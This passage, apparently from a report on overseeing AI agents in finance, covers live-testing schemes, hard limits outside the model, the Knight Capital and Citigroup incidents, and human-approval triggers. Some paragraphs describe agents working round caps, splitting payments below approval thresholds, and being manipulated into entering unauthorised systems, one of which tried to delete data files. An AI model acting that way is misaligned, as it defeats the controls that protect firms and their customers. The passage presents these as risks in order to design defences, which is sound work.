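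In Britain, firms can do some of this with the regulator's help. The FCA (2025) set up AI Live Testing within its AI Lab and planned two groups of about five to ten firms each. The first group started in late 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, according to Professional Paraplanner's *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing* (2026). The second is testing uses that include credit-score insights, money-laundering detection and payments by agents. FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA to live test AI* (2026) lists eight participants in this group. The FCA and Advai, a company that tests AI systems, support them. They began in April 2026 and should finish by the end of the year. The FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

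Mills wants the FCA to expand the AI Lab. The scheme can help firms and the regulator learn how to test, but it is far too small to measure rare failures. The published lists name 15 participants across the two groups. Even if each tested one system and none failed, the failure rate among similar systems could still be 18%. The participants also applied to join, so they may be more careful than other firms.

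### Language models that traded live

The best-known public trial of language models with real money is Alpha Arena, which the AI company Nof1 ran for about 17 days in October and November 2025. Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. All six received the same instructions and numerical market data, but no news. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished up about 22% and DeepSeek's model up about 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%. Together, the six lost roughly $17,000 of their $60,000.

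Seventeen days is too short to tell whether Qwen3 Max can trade and the others can't. Expected profit grows in proportion to time, while the typical size of random gains and losses grows with the square root of time. Suppose a skilled trader's expected profit over a year equals the standard deviation of its yearly results, which would be a good record. Over 17 days, its expected profit is only 0.22 standard deviations. It would make a profit about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a trader with no skill and no costs. The expected profit reaches two standard deviations only after four years, by which time the vendor will probably have withdrawn the model. All six models also faced the same price movements, so the contest was closer to one trial than to six.

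The results also depended on how the prompt presented the data, and the contest might have had a different winner with a slightly different prompt. Nof1 reported that in early trials several models misread prices listed from newest to oldest, even though the prompt stated the order, and so traded wrongly. Listing the oldest prices first fixed this.

Other trials ran on live prices. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), which Gong (2026) cites in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Qian and colleagues tested agents on shares and cryptocurrencies. They found that the software around the language model, which determined how an agent gathered information and handled risk, affected results more than the choice of model. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), Yu, Li and You followed 21 models for 50 days and found that a high rank on a popular chatbot leaderboard did not imply better trading. Even over 50 days, the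 skilled trader above would still finish ahead only about 64% of the time.

Short trials are more useful for checking whether agents follow their mandates than for ranking them by profit. An agent that trades every few minutes makes thousands of decisions in two weeks, and the firm can check each one against the mandate. Those decisions aren't fully independent, but a breach is informative even if the agent made money. The firm should therefore spend more time reviewing the order log than the final balance.

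### What a reviewer should ask for

The person who signs the release should first see exactly what the firm tested: the model version, the full prompt, the tools and the permissions. If any of these differ from what the firm will release, the test results are for a different system. She should also see the pass marks, proof that they were set before the tests, and how many versions the developers tried.

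For each group of situations, she needs the number of distinct scenarios, the number of failures and the highest failure rate consistent with the results. A 99.9% success rate over 30,000 runs still means 30 failures, and all 30 could be the same unauthorised payment. She should read the worst failures herself and ask for the results on hidden scenarios, the dates covered by any replay, compared with the model's training cutoff, and the unexplained disagreements from the parallel run.

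Finally, she should ask what the firm did not test. If the firm lists no gaps, probably nobody looked for them. If nobody tested the agent with two banks down at once, the mandate can require it to stop and ask when that happens.

### When to test again

A test result goes out of date when the system or its surroundings change. The Financial Stability Board's final text, as quoted by PYMNTS, warns that highly autonomous agents may act "outside intended boundaries" and disrupt connected systems. Each new tool connects an agent to one more system it could disrupt. Repeating every test after every edit would be expensive, so the amount of retesting should depend on the change.

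| Change | What can go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any behaviour may differ, including in cases the old version handled well | All scenarios, red-teaming and a parallel run; a replay only on data from after the new training period |
| New wording in the prompt | The agent may read an old instruction differently | All scenarios in several wordings, including ordinary days |
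| New tool or permission | The agent gains new routes to its goal | Red-teaming of the new tool, and scenarios that combine it with each old one |
| New market, product or type of customer | Past results may not apply | New scenarios, a parallel run and a fresh start with small sums |
| Higher spending limit | Larger actions may move prices or attract fraud | Scenarios at the new size, then a gradual increase |

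A vendor can change its model without the firm noticing. The firm should ask for a fixed, dated model version in the contract and run the same 50 or so cases every morning to see whether the answers have shifted. When someone changes the agent, the mandate's expiry clause gives staff time to repeat the tests. Changes in the market don't trigger that clause, because nobody has edited anything. Before she signs, the reviewer should therefore name market conditions that require a new test, such as a doubling of daily price swings or the failure of a major bank.

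## Limits enforced outside the model

Tests cover only events that somebody thought of, and an agent may misread or ignore its written mandate. A firm can still use hard limits to decide in advance how much it could lose. These are caps or bans that separate software enforces and the model cannot change.

### Why a limit needs no forecast

Suppose every payment the treasury agent proposes has to pass through a small program that rejects any payment that would take the day's total above $500,000. The agent then cannot pay out more than that in a day. Because the program checks only the amounts, the cap holds whether a fraudster fooled the agent, its vendor changed the model, the agent interpreted its goal in a strange way, or something happened that nobody had imagined.

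This argument holds only if every payment goes through the program. An agent that can also email instructions to the bank can bypass it. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) make the same assumption about the control system for banks they designed in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*. They accept that a bank should narrow or reject the design if important actions bypass its checks. The agent must also be unable to change the cap or the running total, and the program must count something close to what the firm can lose. If the program crashes, payments should stop rather than go through unchecked. A firm can test all of this fairly completely because the program is short and does one thing.

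### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, set out the causes in a 2013 settlement, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

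Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares already traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

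In July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check. The switch started the new code on seven servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg.

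From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30, because Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The eighth server then kept sending orders to the market for customer orders it had already filled. SMARS stayed connected to the market while staff looked for the fault. Trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, so new orders triggered it there too.

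SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight unintentionally ended up with $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and a short position of $3.15 billion in 74 others. Other investors were also affected, because the price of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

Knight had a $2 million cap on the account that received the unwanted shares, but no software connected that cap to SMARS. Staff had to watch a screen that did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The unwanted positions grew by nearly $2.5 million a second on average, so an enforced cap would have stopped SMARS after about a second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions. At that rate, a $2 million position would have cost it $140,000, plus losses on any orders already on their way to the exchanges.

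The SEC also criticised Knight's response to an earlier accident. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider whether its controls would stop bad orders from any system, for any reason. A general limit on losses would have covered both accidents, even though the wrong orders had unrelated causes.

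### What Knight does and does not teach

SMARS followed fixed rules, learned nothing and had no goal of its own, so the case provides no evidence about how often learning systems fail. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the failure. Such a check would not prevent a lending model's mistake about an unfamiliar applicant, because the model can make that mistake even when every server is running the right code.

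Knight's case shows that fixed rules can surprise their owner. In principle, anyone could have read the code and predicted the result, but only by connecting decisions from 2003, 2005 and 2012. The case also shows how little time people have to diagnose a fast system while it is running. Both points apply at least as strongly to systems that are harder to read.

Limits on learning agents have to hold against a system that searches for alternatives, a difficulty Knight did not face. SMARS repeated one mistake and would not have looked for a way past a cap. An agent whose payment is rejected may try a smaller payment, another account or another tool because it is still trying to finish its task. Its mistakes may also look like ordinary business, whereas Knight's were visible within minutes.

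### Kinds of limit

The table shows how the main kinds of limit might apply to the two invented systems.

| Limit | Treasury agent | Lending model |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one action | No payment above $250,000 | No loan above $25,000 |
| Rate | One payment a minute | 12,000 decisions a day |
| Price band | No deposit more than half a percentage point from the market's average rate | No interest rate outside the lender's published range |
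| Total exposure | No more than $5 million on deposit at any one bank | No more than $1 million lent to any one employer's staff |
| Permitted counterparties | Approved banks and established suppliers | Applicants whose identity the lender has verified |
| Least privilege (only the access a task needs) | Can propose a payment but cannot edit a supplier's bank details | Can read an application but cannot change it |

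Some of these limits would have contained the surprises described earlier, even if the people who set them had not foreseen those cases. The price band blocks the 30-day deposit at 5% when the market pays 4%. The cap on loan size limits the lender's loss on the applicant who typed two extra zeros to $25,000. If a large employer closes, the lender can lose no more than $1 million in principal on loans to its staff, even if nobody at the lender knows about the closure.

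### What trading rules require

In the United States, the main rule on such limits is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced it for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through their connection. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires these brokers to have controls reasonably designed to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that exceed set prices or sizes or look like duplicates. Only people and accounts the broker has authorised may use its trading systems.

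The broker must keep the financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot loosen the limits on his own algorithm. The broker must also review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

The market access rule lets brokers set their own caps, so a careless broker could set them too high to have any effect. Certification also gives little protection. The rule already applied to Knight in August 2012, and its chief executive had signed a certificate that March. The certificate mistakenly said only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and he did not notice. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

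RTS 6, the EU standards for algorithmic trading, is more specific about the types of control. The version kept in British law, under the heading *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires price collars, which block or cancel orders outside set prices, and caps on the value and volume of an order and on the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires a throttle that switches the system off after a trading strategy has run a set number of times, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. SMARS made about 19,000 trades for each customer order, so almost any sensible throttle would have stopped it.

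Exchanges add limits that the firm does not control. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires trading venues to apply their own price collars and order caps, so a venue may still reject an order if the firm's own limit fails. But a venue has data only on the orders it receives, so it cannot cap the firm's total position across several venues. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which contains RTS 6, also calls for live alerts and post-trade checks.

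### Limits on payments

Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, points out that a trading signal can be wrong without moving any assets, whereas a payment instruction changes who owns or owes what. He argues that these systems are valuable because they widen the range of actions a firm can safely delegate, not because they give agents as much freedom as possible. A spending cap fits this argument, since a firm that would never give an agent access to its whole bank account may be willing to let it spend up to $500,000.

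The most direct spending cap is a separate account that holds only what the agent may spend and has no overdraft. The bank then enforces the limit, and nothing the agent does to the firm's software can raise it. The cap stops working if another program refills the account whenever the balance runs low.

Firms have long required two people to approve large payments, a control known as dual authorisation. The second approval helps only if the two people can catch different mistakes. If each approver misses one false invoice in ten and their mistakes are independent, both miss one in 100. If the second approver copies the first, they still miss one in ten. Two agents that run on the same language model are probably closer to the second case, so a firm should not count them as two approvers.

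In its June 2026 draft, the Financial Stability Board suggests requiring human approval or dual authorisation for agents' transactions above a certain value. It also suggests keeping a record of each agent's transactions and restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, so that a person carries out the payment. The draft presents these measures as options rather than a binding standard. The payment firm might let separate software release the treasury agent's small payments to established suppliers and send the rest to a person, rather than have staff carry out all 400 of the agent's daily transactions. That departs from the draft's wording, but the agent still has no direct access to the payment system.

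The Board also recommends least privilege for agents and for any sub-agents they create. Otherwise, an agent that cannot change a supplier's bank details could start a sub-agent that can. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues at the consultancy Deloitte add that permissions should expire and that banks should cap how often an agent can call an outside tool. Expiry matters because firms tend to add permissions for one job and forget to remove them, much as Knight left Power Peg in place.

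### Working out the maximum loss

Suppose the treasury agent can make at most r payments a minute of at most m dollars each, and staff need t minutes to notice a problem and stop it. The most it can pay out wrongly is about

m × r × t

If the system makes one payment a minute, each capped at $250,000, and stopping it takes ten minutes, it can send out at most $2.5 million in that time. This is just under $2.6 million, the loss at which delegation would no longer be financially worthwhile if such an event happened once every 500 days.

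The margin is smaller than one payment. If the first bad payment leaves at 9:00 and the stop takes effect just after 9:10, an eleventh payment gets through and the total is $2.75 million. A cap of $230,000 would keep even eleven payments below the break-even. The calculation also leaves out knock-on costs, such as defaulting on a loan because the money is gone.

The size and rate caps are hard limits, but the ten minutes is an estimate of how quickly staff will react. If they took 45 minutes, as Knight's did, the loss could reach $11.25 million. If the agent ran unwatched from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m., it could make 840 payments, enough to empty the account. The firm should block payments when nobody is on duty, or add a cap on the total that does not depend on anyone's reaction.

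The firm could set a $500,000 daily cap on total payments to payees whose bank details are less than 30 days old, where fraud is more likely. The same cap on all payments would be useless, since the firm's bills can reach $8 million. The agent could still overpay established suppliers, which the narrower cap wouldn't cover, but the firm has a better chance of recovering money from a company it deals with every month.

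Tighter limits can be cheap. Halving the size cap to $125,000 halves the maximum loss to $1.25 million. If eight payments a day fall between the two caps, a person has to spend 24 minutes a day handling them, which costs $16 at $40 an hour. If the worst case came once in 500 days, the lower cap would save an average of $2,500 a day. It would still be worth having if the worst case came only once in 70,000 days.

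### Small actions that add up

A cap on each payment does not stop an agent from paying $1 million in four parts. The mandate forbids splitting payments, but the agent might disobey it. Goss and colleagues warn that several agents could learn to stay below approval thresholds while each step complies with policy, which they call "approval-threshold arbitrage". They describe this as a possible risk, not something a bank has reported.

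Limits should cap total payments by payee and by period, as well as the size of each payment. All agents should share one running total, because five agents with separate caps of $500,000 can lose $2.5 million between them.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues at Santander's AI laboratory note that individually valid permissions can combine into a chain of actions that nobody authorised. Suppose one agent may update supplier records and another may pay suppliers. If a false email leads the first to change a supplier's bank account number, the second will then pay the thief, even though neither agent has exceeded its permissions. The firm can break this chain by blocking payments to a changed account until a person has confirmed it with the supplier.

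Caps do little to prevent small, repeated losses. If the agent overpays by $5 on each of its 400 daily transactions, the firm loses $2,000 a day, or $500,000 a year, without coming near any cap. The firm has to find these overpayments by comparing payments with invoices.

### Limits on the wrong quantity

Knight limited the price of each customer order to 9.5% above the market for purchases and 9.5% below it for sales. This could not stop a program that bought far too many shares at reasonable prices. The control also did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the losses. For some trading groups, Knight did not count unfilled orders towards position limits. RTS 6 closes this gap by requiring firms to count every order towards their limits as soon as they send it.

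A limit on Knight's net position would also have been misleading. Knight had bought only $350 million more than it had sold short, about 5% of the $6.65 billion at risk. For each limit, a firm should work out the largest loss that could occur without breaching it. Knight's compliance staff had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, which could not show that the controls measured the wrong thing.

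The treasury agent's payment caps have a similar gap. On the day the deposit platform closed, the 30-day deposit locked up the firm's money, though none of it was lost. The firm needs a minimum cash balance as well as a cap on its payments. Keeping a full day's bills of $8 million in the account would cost about $880 a night in lost interest at 4%, and most of those bills can be paid a day late for a small fee. If the firm sets aside only the $50,000 it owes in loan interest, in an account the agent cannot use for anything else, it avoids the $200,000 default for about $5 a night.

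### Limits that block a needed action

Suppose the payment firm's main bank is failing and the firm has $10 million there. At $250,000 a minute, the agent needs 40 minutes to move the money. If the destination account is new and the $500,000 daily cap applies, it needs 20 days.

RTS 6 requires investment firms to have a procedure for submitting an order that their own limits have blocked. The exception must be temporary, apply to a specific trade and be made only in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify it, and a designated person must authorise it. A payment firm could copy this procedure, but the staff who verify and authorise exceptions may be hard to reach in a crisis, and a fraudster can invent an emergency to get a limit lifted.

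It seems better to prepare some exceptions in advance. The firm could open an account at a second bank, lock its details into the payment software and allow transfers of any size to that account alone. An agent that misused this exception could still cause a late payment, but the money would stay in the firm's accounts. Raising every limit enough to cover the worst day would be much more dangerous, because the higher limits would also apply on every other day.

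This problem is harder for trading firms. If a firm has bought $50 million of shares and a cap blocks the sale that would offset the risk, the firm is left more exposed. The firm can exempt orders that reduce its position, but the exemption must use a separate record of what the firm holds. At Knight, another part of the order system had recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but that information never reached SMARS.

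### Harms that no sum captures

A refused loan costs the lender nothing in its accounts, so the lending model could refuse every applicant without breaching any limit on lending. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues prove that checks on single decisions can also miss unfair refusals, using a simple case in which a lender marks down applicants it has less information about.

Suppose two groups, one with long credit histories and one with short ones, are equally creditworthy, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 600 and a standard deviation of 50. A lender subtracts 10 points from the first group's scores and 40 from the second's, then approves anyone whose adjusted score is at least 580. It approves 58% of the first group and 34% of the second. Any two applicants with the same adjusted score get the same decision, so the lender passes a check for consistent treatment.

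As a remedy, they propose monitoring results across all applicants and comparing them with what the lender expected. In one of their simulations, this gave an earlier warning than waiting for a forbidden outcome. They built the simulation to illustrate the idea and do not claim that the method works in a real bank.

A lender could turn such a comparison into a partial hard limit. If approvals for people with short credit histories fell ten percentage points below the expected rate, separate software could stop automatic refusals for that group and send those cases to staff. With 1,000 such applicants a day and 34% approved, staff would have about 660 refusals to review, or 33 hours of work. This would limit how many people the model could refuse before anyone looked. It would not help if the expected rate was unfair, because results close to that rate would not trigger the limit.

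## Human approval: when the system must ask

Hard limits block actions that a firm would never want. Many actions within those limits are still unwise on a particular day, so a firm can also set approval triggers, which are conditions, chosen in advance, under which the system must get a person's consent. The firm needs enough triggers to catch expensive mistakes, but not so many that the reviewer stops reading the requests.

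### What a review is worth

The basic theory comes from work on machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) showed that such a machine performs best if it refers some characters to a person, which engineers call the reject option. It should refer a character whenever the chance of misreading it exceeds the cost of a referral divided by the cost of an error.

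Chow's rule treats a referral as a fixed cost. A firm also has to allow for reviewers who miss mistakes. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if it is, c the cost of a review and r the chance that the reviewer catches the error. Without a review, the firm loses pL on average. With one, it pays c and still suffers the errors the reviewer misses, a total of c + p(1 − r)L. Asking is therefore cheaper when

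p × L × r > c

Suppose a review costs $15, which covers about 22 minutes of work at $40 an hour. That is long enough to read an invoice and phone the supplier. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors and a wrong payment loses the whole sum, the treasury agent should ask for approval of any payment above $25 divided by p, where p is the probability that the payment is wrong.

| Chance that the payment is wrong | Ask about payments above |
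|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $250,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $25,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $2,500 |
| 1 in 10 | $250 |

Given the same figures, few firms would review every transaction. Reviewing all 400 daily transactions would cost $6,000, the agent's entire saving. At the ordinary error rate of 1 in 10,000 and an average cost of $20,000 per error, the reviews would prevent only $480 in losses a day.

Reviewers also stop good payments. If a reviewer wrongly holds 2% of them and each hold leads to a $500 late fee, the average review costs about $10 more. The thresholds then rise by two-thirds, to roughly $417,000 for familiar payments and $4,150 for those with a 1 in 100 chance of error.

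The choice of L matters even more for the lending model. A three-minute review of an application costs $2. If a mistaken refusal costs the lender $300 in lost profit, and a reviewer would catch 60% of such mistakes, a review pays for itself when the chance of a mistake exceeds 1 in 90. But the applicant may have to borrow elsewhere and pay $2,000 more in interest. A lender that also counted the applicant's loss would review any refusal with more than a 1 in 690 chance of being wrong.

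### Why a fixed amount fails in a new situation

The simplest trigger is the payment amount, since any payment system can check it. A $250,000 trigger suits the treasury agent as long as its payments are familiar. But suppose a supplier emails to say that its bank account has changed, and one such email in 100 is fraudulent. A $200,000 payment to the new account is under the trigger and goes out unreviewed, even though a $15 review would prevent $1,200 in losses on average.

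Lowering the trigger to $2,500 for all payments would fix this, but if 300 of the 400 daily transactions exceed that amount, the reviews would cost $4,500 a day, three-quarters of the agent's saving. Nearly all of that money would be spent checking payments that were never in doubt.

The firm does better if it lowers the approval threshold when the chance of error rises. It could keep a threshold of $250,000 for familiar payments and use $2,500 when the payee's details have changed, a usual data feed is missing, the agent is using a tool for the first time, or a novelty detector has flagged the case. Separate software should check these conditions wherever it can, because an agent that estimates its own chance of error will not ask for approval when it is confident and wrong.

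An outsider may also have manipulated the agent. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the Financial Stability Board's final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent attempted to delete data files, so the insurer could hardly have relied on it to ask for approval first.

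In a new situation nobody knows p, but a manager can calculate how large p must be for a review to be worth its cost. That threshold is c divided by rL, or 1 in 2,000 for a $50,000 payment. The manager doesn't need to know whether the chance of fraud is 1 in 50 or 1 in 500, because both are above the threshold.

Unfamiliar cases are also harder to review. A reviewer may catch 60% of ordinary errors because she has seen hundreds of them, but only 10% of errors in a kind of transaction she has never handled. With a 1 in 100 chance of error, the trigger then rises from $2,500 to $15,000. If she has almost no chance of spotting the error, her approval adds almost no protection, however large the payment. The firm should then send the request to someone who can judge it, or use its fallback.

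### Models that learn when to defer

A lender with limited staff can waste their time by referring the applications its model is least certain about, since these may be just as hard for a person. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel trained models to defer to a person on cases where the person is likely to do better. The models learn this from records of people's decisions as well as from outcomes.

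In the following invented example, staff can review only one of two groups, each with 1,000 applications.

| | Model's error rate | Staff's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| People with irregular incomes | 10% | 15% |
| People new to the country | 8% | 2% |

The model is less reliable on irregular incomes, so a rule based on its uncertainty sends that group to staff. Staff make 150 errors on that group and the model makes 80 on the newcomers, a total of 230. A model that has learned to defer sends the newcomers to staff instead, perhaps because staff can read foreign bank statements. Staff then make 20 errors and the model makes 100, a total of 120.

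Deferral works only for kinds of cases that people have already decided and whose results are known. A truly new situation has no such records, so the model has to extrapolate about both the reviewer and the case. The records also go out of date if staff who once handled every application now see only the ones the model passes on. Deferral is therefore a good way to divide familiar work between the model and staff, but the firm still needs fixed triggers for unfamiliar cases.

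### Citigroup's 711 warnings

These calculations depend on the reviewer's catch rate, which a firm can easily overestimate. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, the American bank's London trading business, meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed a figure into the field for the number of units instead of the one for the value, according to the notice fining the bank (FCA, 2024). This created a basket worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

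At 8:56 a.m. a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which the trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, and the rest were soft blocks, which the trader could override. The trader did not notice the mistake and overrode all the soft blocks. Two hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the basket. A second pop-up, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", then displayed a total value, and the sale still went ahead.

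According to the FCA, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion, and the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader had meant to sell, before the trader cancelled the order.

The FCA fined the bank £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, fined it another £33.9 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) cites failures of care, risk management and organisation, and a breach of its rule on controls for algorithmic trading. Markets Media's *Citi Fined £61.6m for ‘Fat Finger’ Trade* (2024) reports that the PRA investigated the period from April 2018 to May 2022, so it was concerned with four years of weak controls and not just one morning's trading. The PRA's fine would have been £48.4 million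 without the 30% discount the bank got for settling.

A person made this mistake, not an AI, and the algorithm followed its instructions. The case matters here because the bank required human confirmation, and the person asked confirmed an absurd order. That person had made the error, and so was probably the least likely to notice it. The list also mixed the one important fact with hundreds of minor warnings. But the second pop-up displayed a total, so a clearer message might not have been enough.

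The two hard blocks stopped 56% of the basket's value, while the warnings that relied on the trader's judgement stopped none of it. One accident can't show how often such warnings work, because regulators' notices don't cover the cases where a trader reads a warning and corrects a typing error. But this accident does show that a firm should not rely on a confirmation box to stop an action that no reasonable employee would approve. A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have rejected the order without asking anyone.

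When an action might be right, the request for approval should give the reason for doubt first. If the treasury agent asks to pay a supplier $200,000, its request could begin with the facts that the supplier's account number changed yesterday by email, that nobody has phoned to check, and that the supplier's previous invoices averaged $18,000. The payment software could then hold the money until the reviewer enters the name of the person she spoke to. This adds a few minutes to a review, but it makes skipping the check harder than doing it.

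### What experiments found about reviewers

Human judgement can improve on a model. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) reports a field experiment in which a randomly chosen group of lenders received a slider to adjust a credit model's output, while a control group did not. On average, the adjustments improved on the model's output, which suggests that the lenders had information about their borrowers that the model lacked.

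The European Commission's Joint Research Centre got a more discouraging result in *The impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). It asked 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make lending or hiring decisions with advice from either an AI system designed to be fair or one that discriminated. The professionals were about as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

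The two results are compatible. The lenders could draw on their own knowledge and chose when to use it. The professionals had little to go on except the file and the advice, and a single refusal rarely looks discriminatory because discrimination appears as a pattern across many applicants. A reviewer is worth paying for when she knows something the system does not, or can find it out. For example, she can phone a supplier to check whether an invoice is real, but with just the agent's summary of the invoice, she can only check whether that summary is plausible.

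There is less evidence about people who approve an agent's actions step by step, and much of it comes from software developers. Mitchell and colleagues cite work by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced developers who supervised coding agents. The developers took shortcuts by treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. A treasury clerk could likewise approve a sensible-looking payment plan and not check whether the day's payments followed it.

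Unlike a clerk releasing an instant payment, a developer can usually undo a mistake, so a quick approval may be quite reasonable. Clerks might be more careful because they cannot get the money back, but that needs to be measured, since the Citigroup trader was handling real orders too.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

Mitchell and colleagues list several problems with human approval. One is automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily. People are also more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view, which psychologists call anchoring. An agent that asks for approval all day causes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. And the person who approves an agent's steps is often using the agent to get her own work done, so refusing a request slows her down.

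Because reviewers tire, a firm can add reviews and catch fewer errors. In a hypothetical example, one reviewer checks the 40 riskiest payments a day, each with a 1% chance of error, and catches 60% of the errors, or 0.24 a day. If she also has to check another 160 payments a day, each with a 0.1% chance of error, and the extra load cuts her catch rate to 20%, she catches only 0.11 errors a day. That is less than half as many as before, despite five times as many reviews. Any firm can measure its own rates. A review trigger that looks worthwhile by itself may not be if the extra reviews lower the catch rate for all the other triggers.

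Good automation can also erode the skills that reviewers need. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system handles, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues see early signs of this with AI agents. Experts rely on AI too much, particularly on tasks slightly outside their expertise, and people who learn a job with AI may never learn enough to supervise it. According to DIGIT, the Financial Stability Board's final report also lists workforce deskilling as a risk of AI.

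*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that gathers evidence for its case but does not test it. Many of its examples come from coding, writing and general chatbot use, and none measures how quickly a treasury clerk forgets how to spot a false invoice. The baseline for judging a reviewer also matters, because a clerk who approved 400 invoices a day by hand before the firm used an agent was probably not reading each one closely either.

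The remedies are cheap enough to try without firmer evidence. Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding deliberate friction at important points, rotating reviewers, training them to recognise their own fatigue, and preserving their skills. The payment firm could have staff process ten randomly chosen transactions a day without the agent. The agent saves $15 per transaction, so this would cost $150 a day, or 2.5% of the daily saving. For the largest payments, the reviewer could also record her own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, which would reduce anchoring.

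Training a system on its reviewers' decisions could make matters worse. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. If a tired reviewer approves a bad payment and the firm trains the agent on her decisions, the agent learns that the payment was good. This risk applies to a common suggestion, which the Financial Stability Board makes in its June draft, to record when people override the system and use these records to improve it. A firm should therefore train only on decisions that somebody has checked against what actually happened.

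### Where the Board and Breeden differ

In its final text of October 2026, the Board recommends that firms use risk to decide when to require human approval, CNA reports. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that how closely firms oversee a system should depend on how important and risky its use is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. The practices are voluntary, and smaller firms can adapt them.

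Four months earlier, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England had seemed to take the opposite view in her speech *Agents of change* (2026). She doubted that firms could realistically have a person approve everything an agent does when it trades in financial markets or shops for consumers. She noted that existing regulatory frameworks were not designed with autonomous agents in mind, and thought that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks might be needed.

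The two positions have a lot in common. A list of triggers makes sense only if the agent can do other things without asking, so the Board does not want approval for everything either. Breeden did not argue against approval for particular actions. On the treasury figures, both would presumably reject spending $6,000 a day on reviews that prevent $480 of losses, but would not object to a phone call about a supplier's new account.

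Human approval is hard to require for actions that are both risky and fast. An agent that sends ten orders a second for eight hours sends 288,000. At 15 seconds each, a firm would need 150 people to approve them, and the price would usually have moved before anyone answered. The Board's principle calls for the closest human oversight where the risk is highest, but in fast markets people may not have time to exercise it there.

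The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion among experts from banks, technology firms and universities, which Breeden co-chaired. Members expected that keeping a human in the loop would become harder as firms move agents from back-office work to dealing with markets. One member thought errors might become so hard to detect that firms would have to monitor a system's individual components in real time, as well as its outputs. Harder detection would lower r in the formula and weaken the case for approval even when there is plenty of time. The minutes give members' personal views and no measurements.

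The Board and Breeden also address different audiences. The Board offers practices that a firm can adopt under today's rules. Breeden asks whether those rules are adequate, including how a customer gives consent when an agent makes many purchases and who pays if one is wrong. For example, a customer who tells an agent to keep the fridge full approves once but may be charged fifty times, and a bank's internal triggers can't settle whether that approval covers every purchase.

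For actions that are both risky and fast, a firm has three reasonable options. It can have a person approve a whole class of actions in advance, with hard limits on the total. It can slow the action down, since many payments only look urgent. A four-hour wait before the first payment to a new account, for example, will usually do little harm. If neither is possible, the firm should not delegate the action. The worst choice is to call the system "human in the loop" because someone watches a screen, since the firm will then trust a check that cannot work.

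### Choosing a form of oversight

Approval of each action is one of several forms of oversight in the Board's draft. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Form | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person approves every decision | A clerk confirms each new payee |
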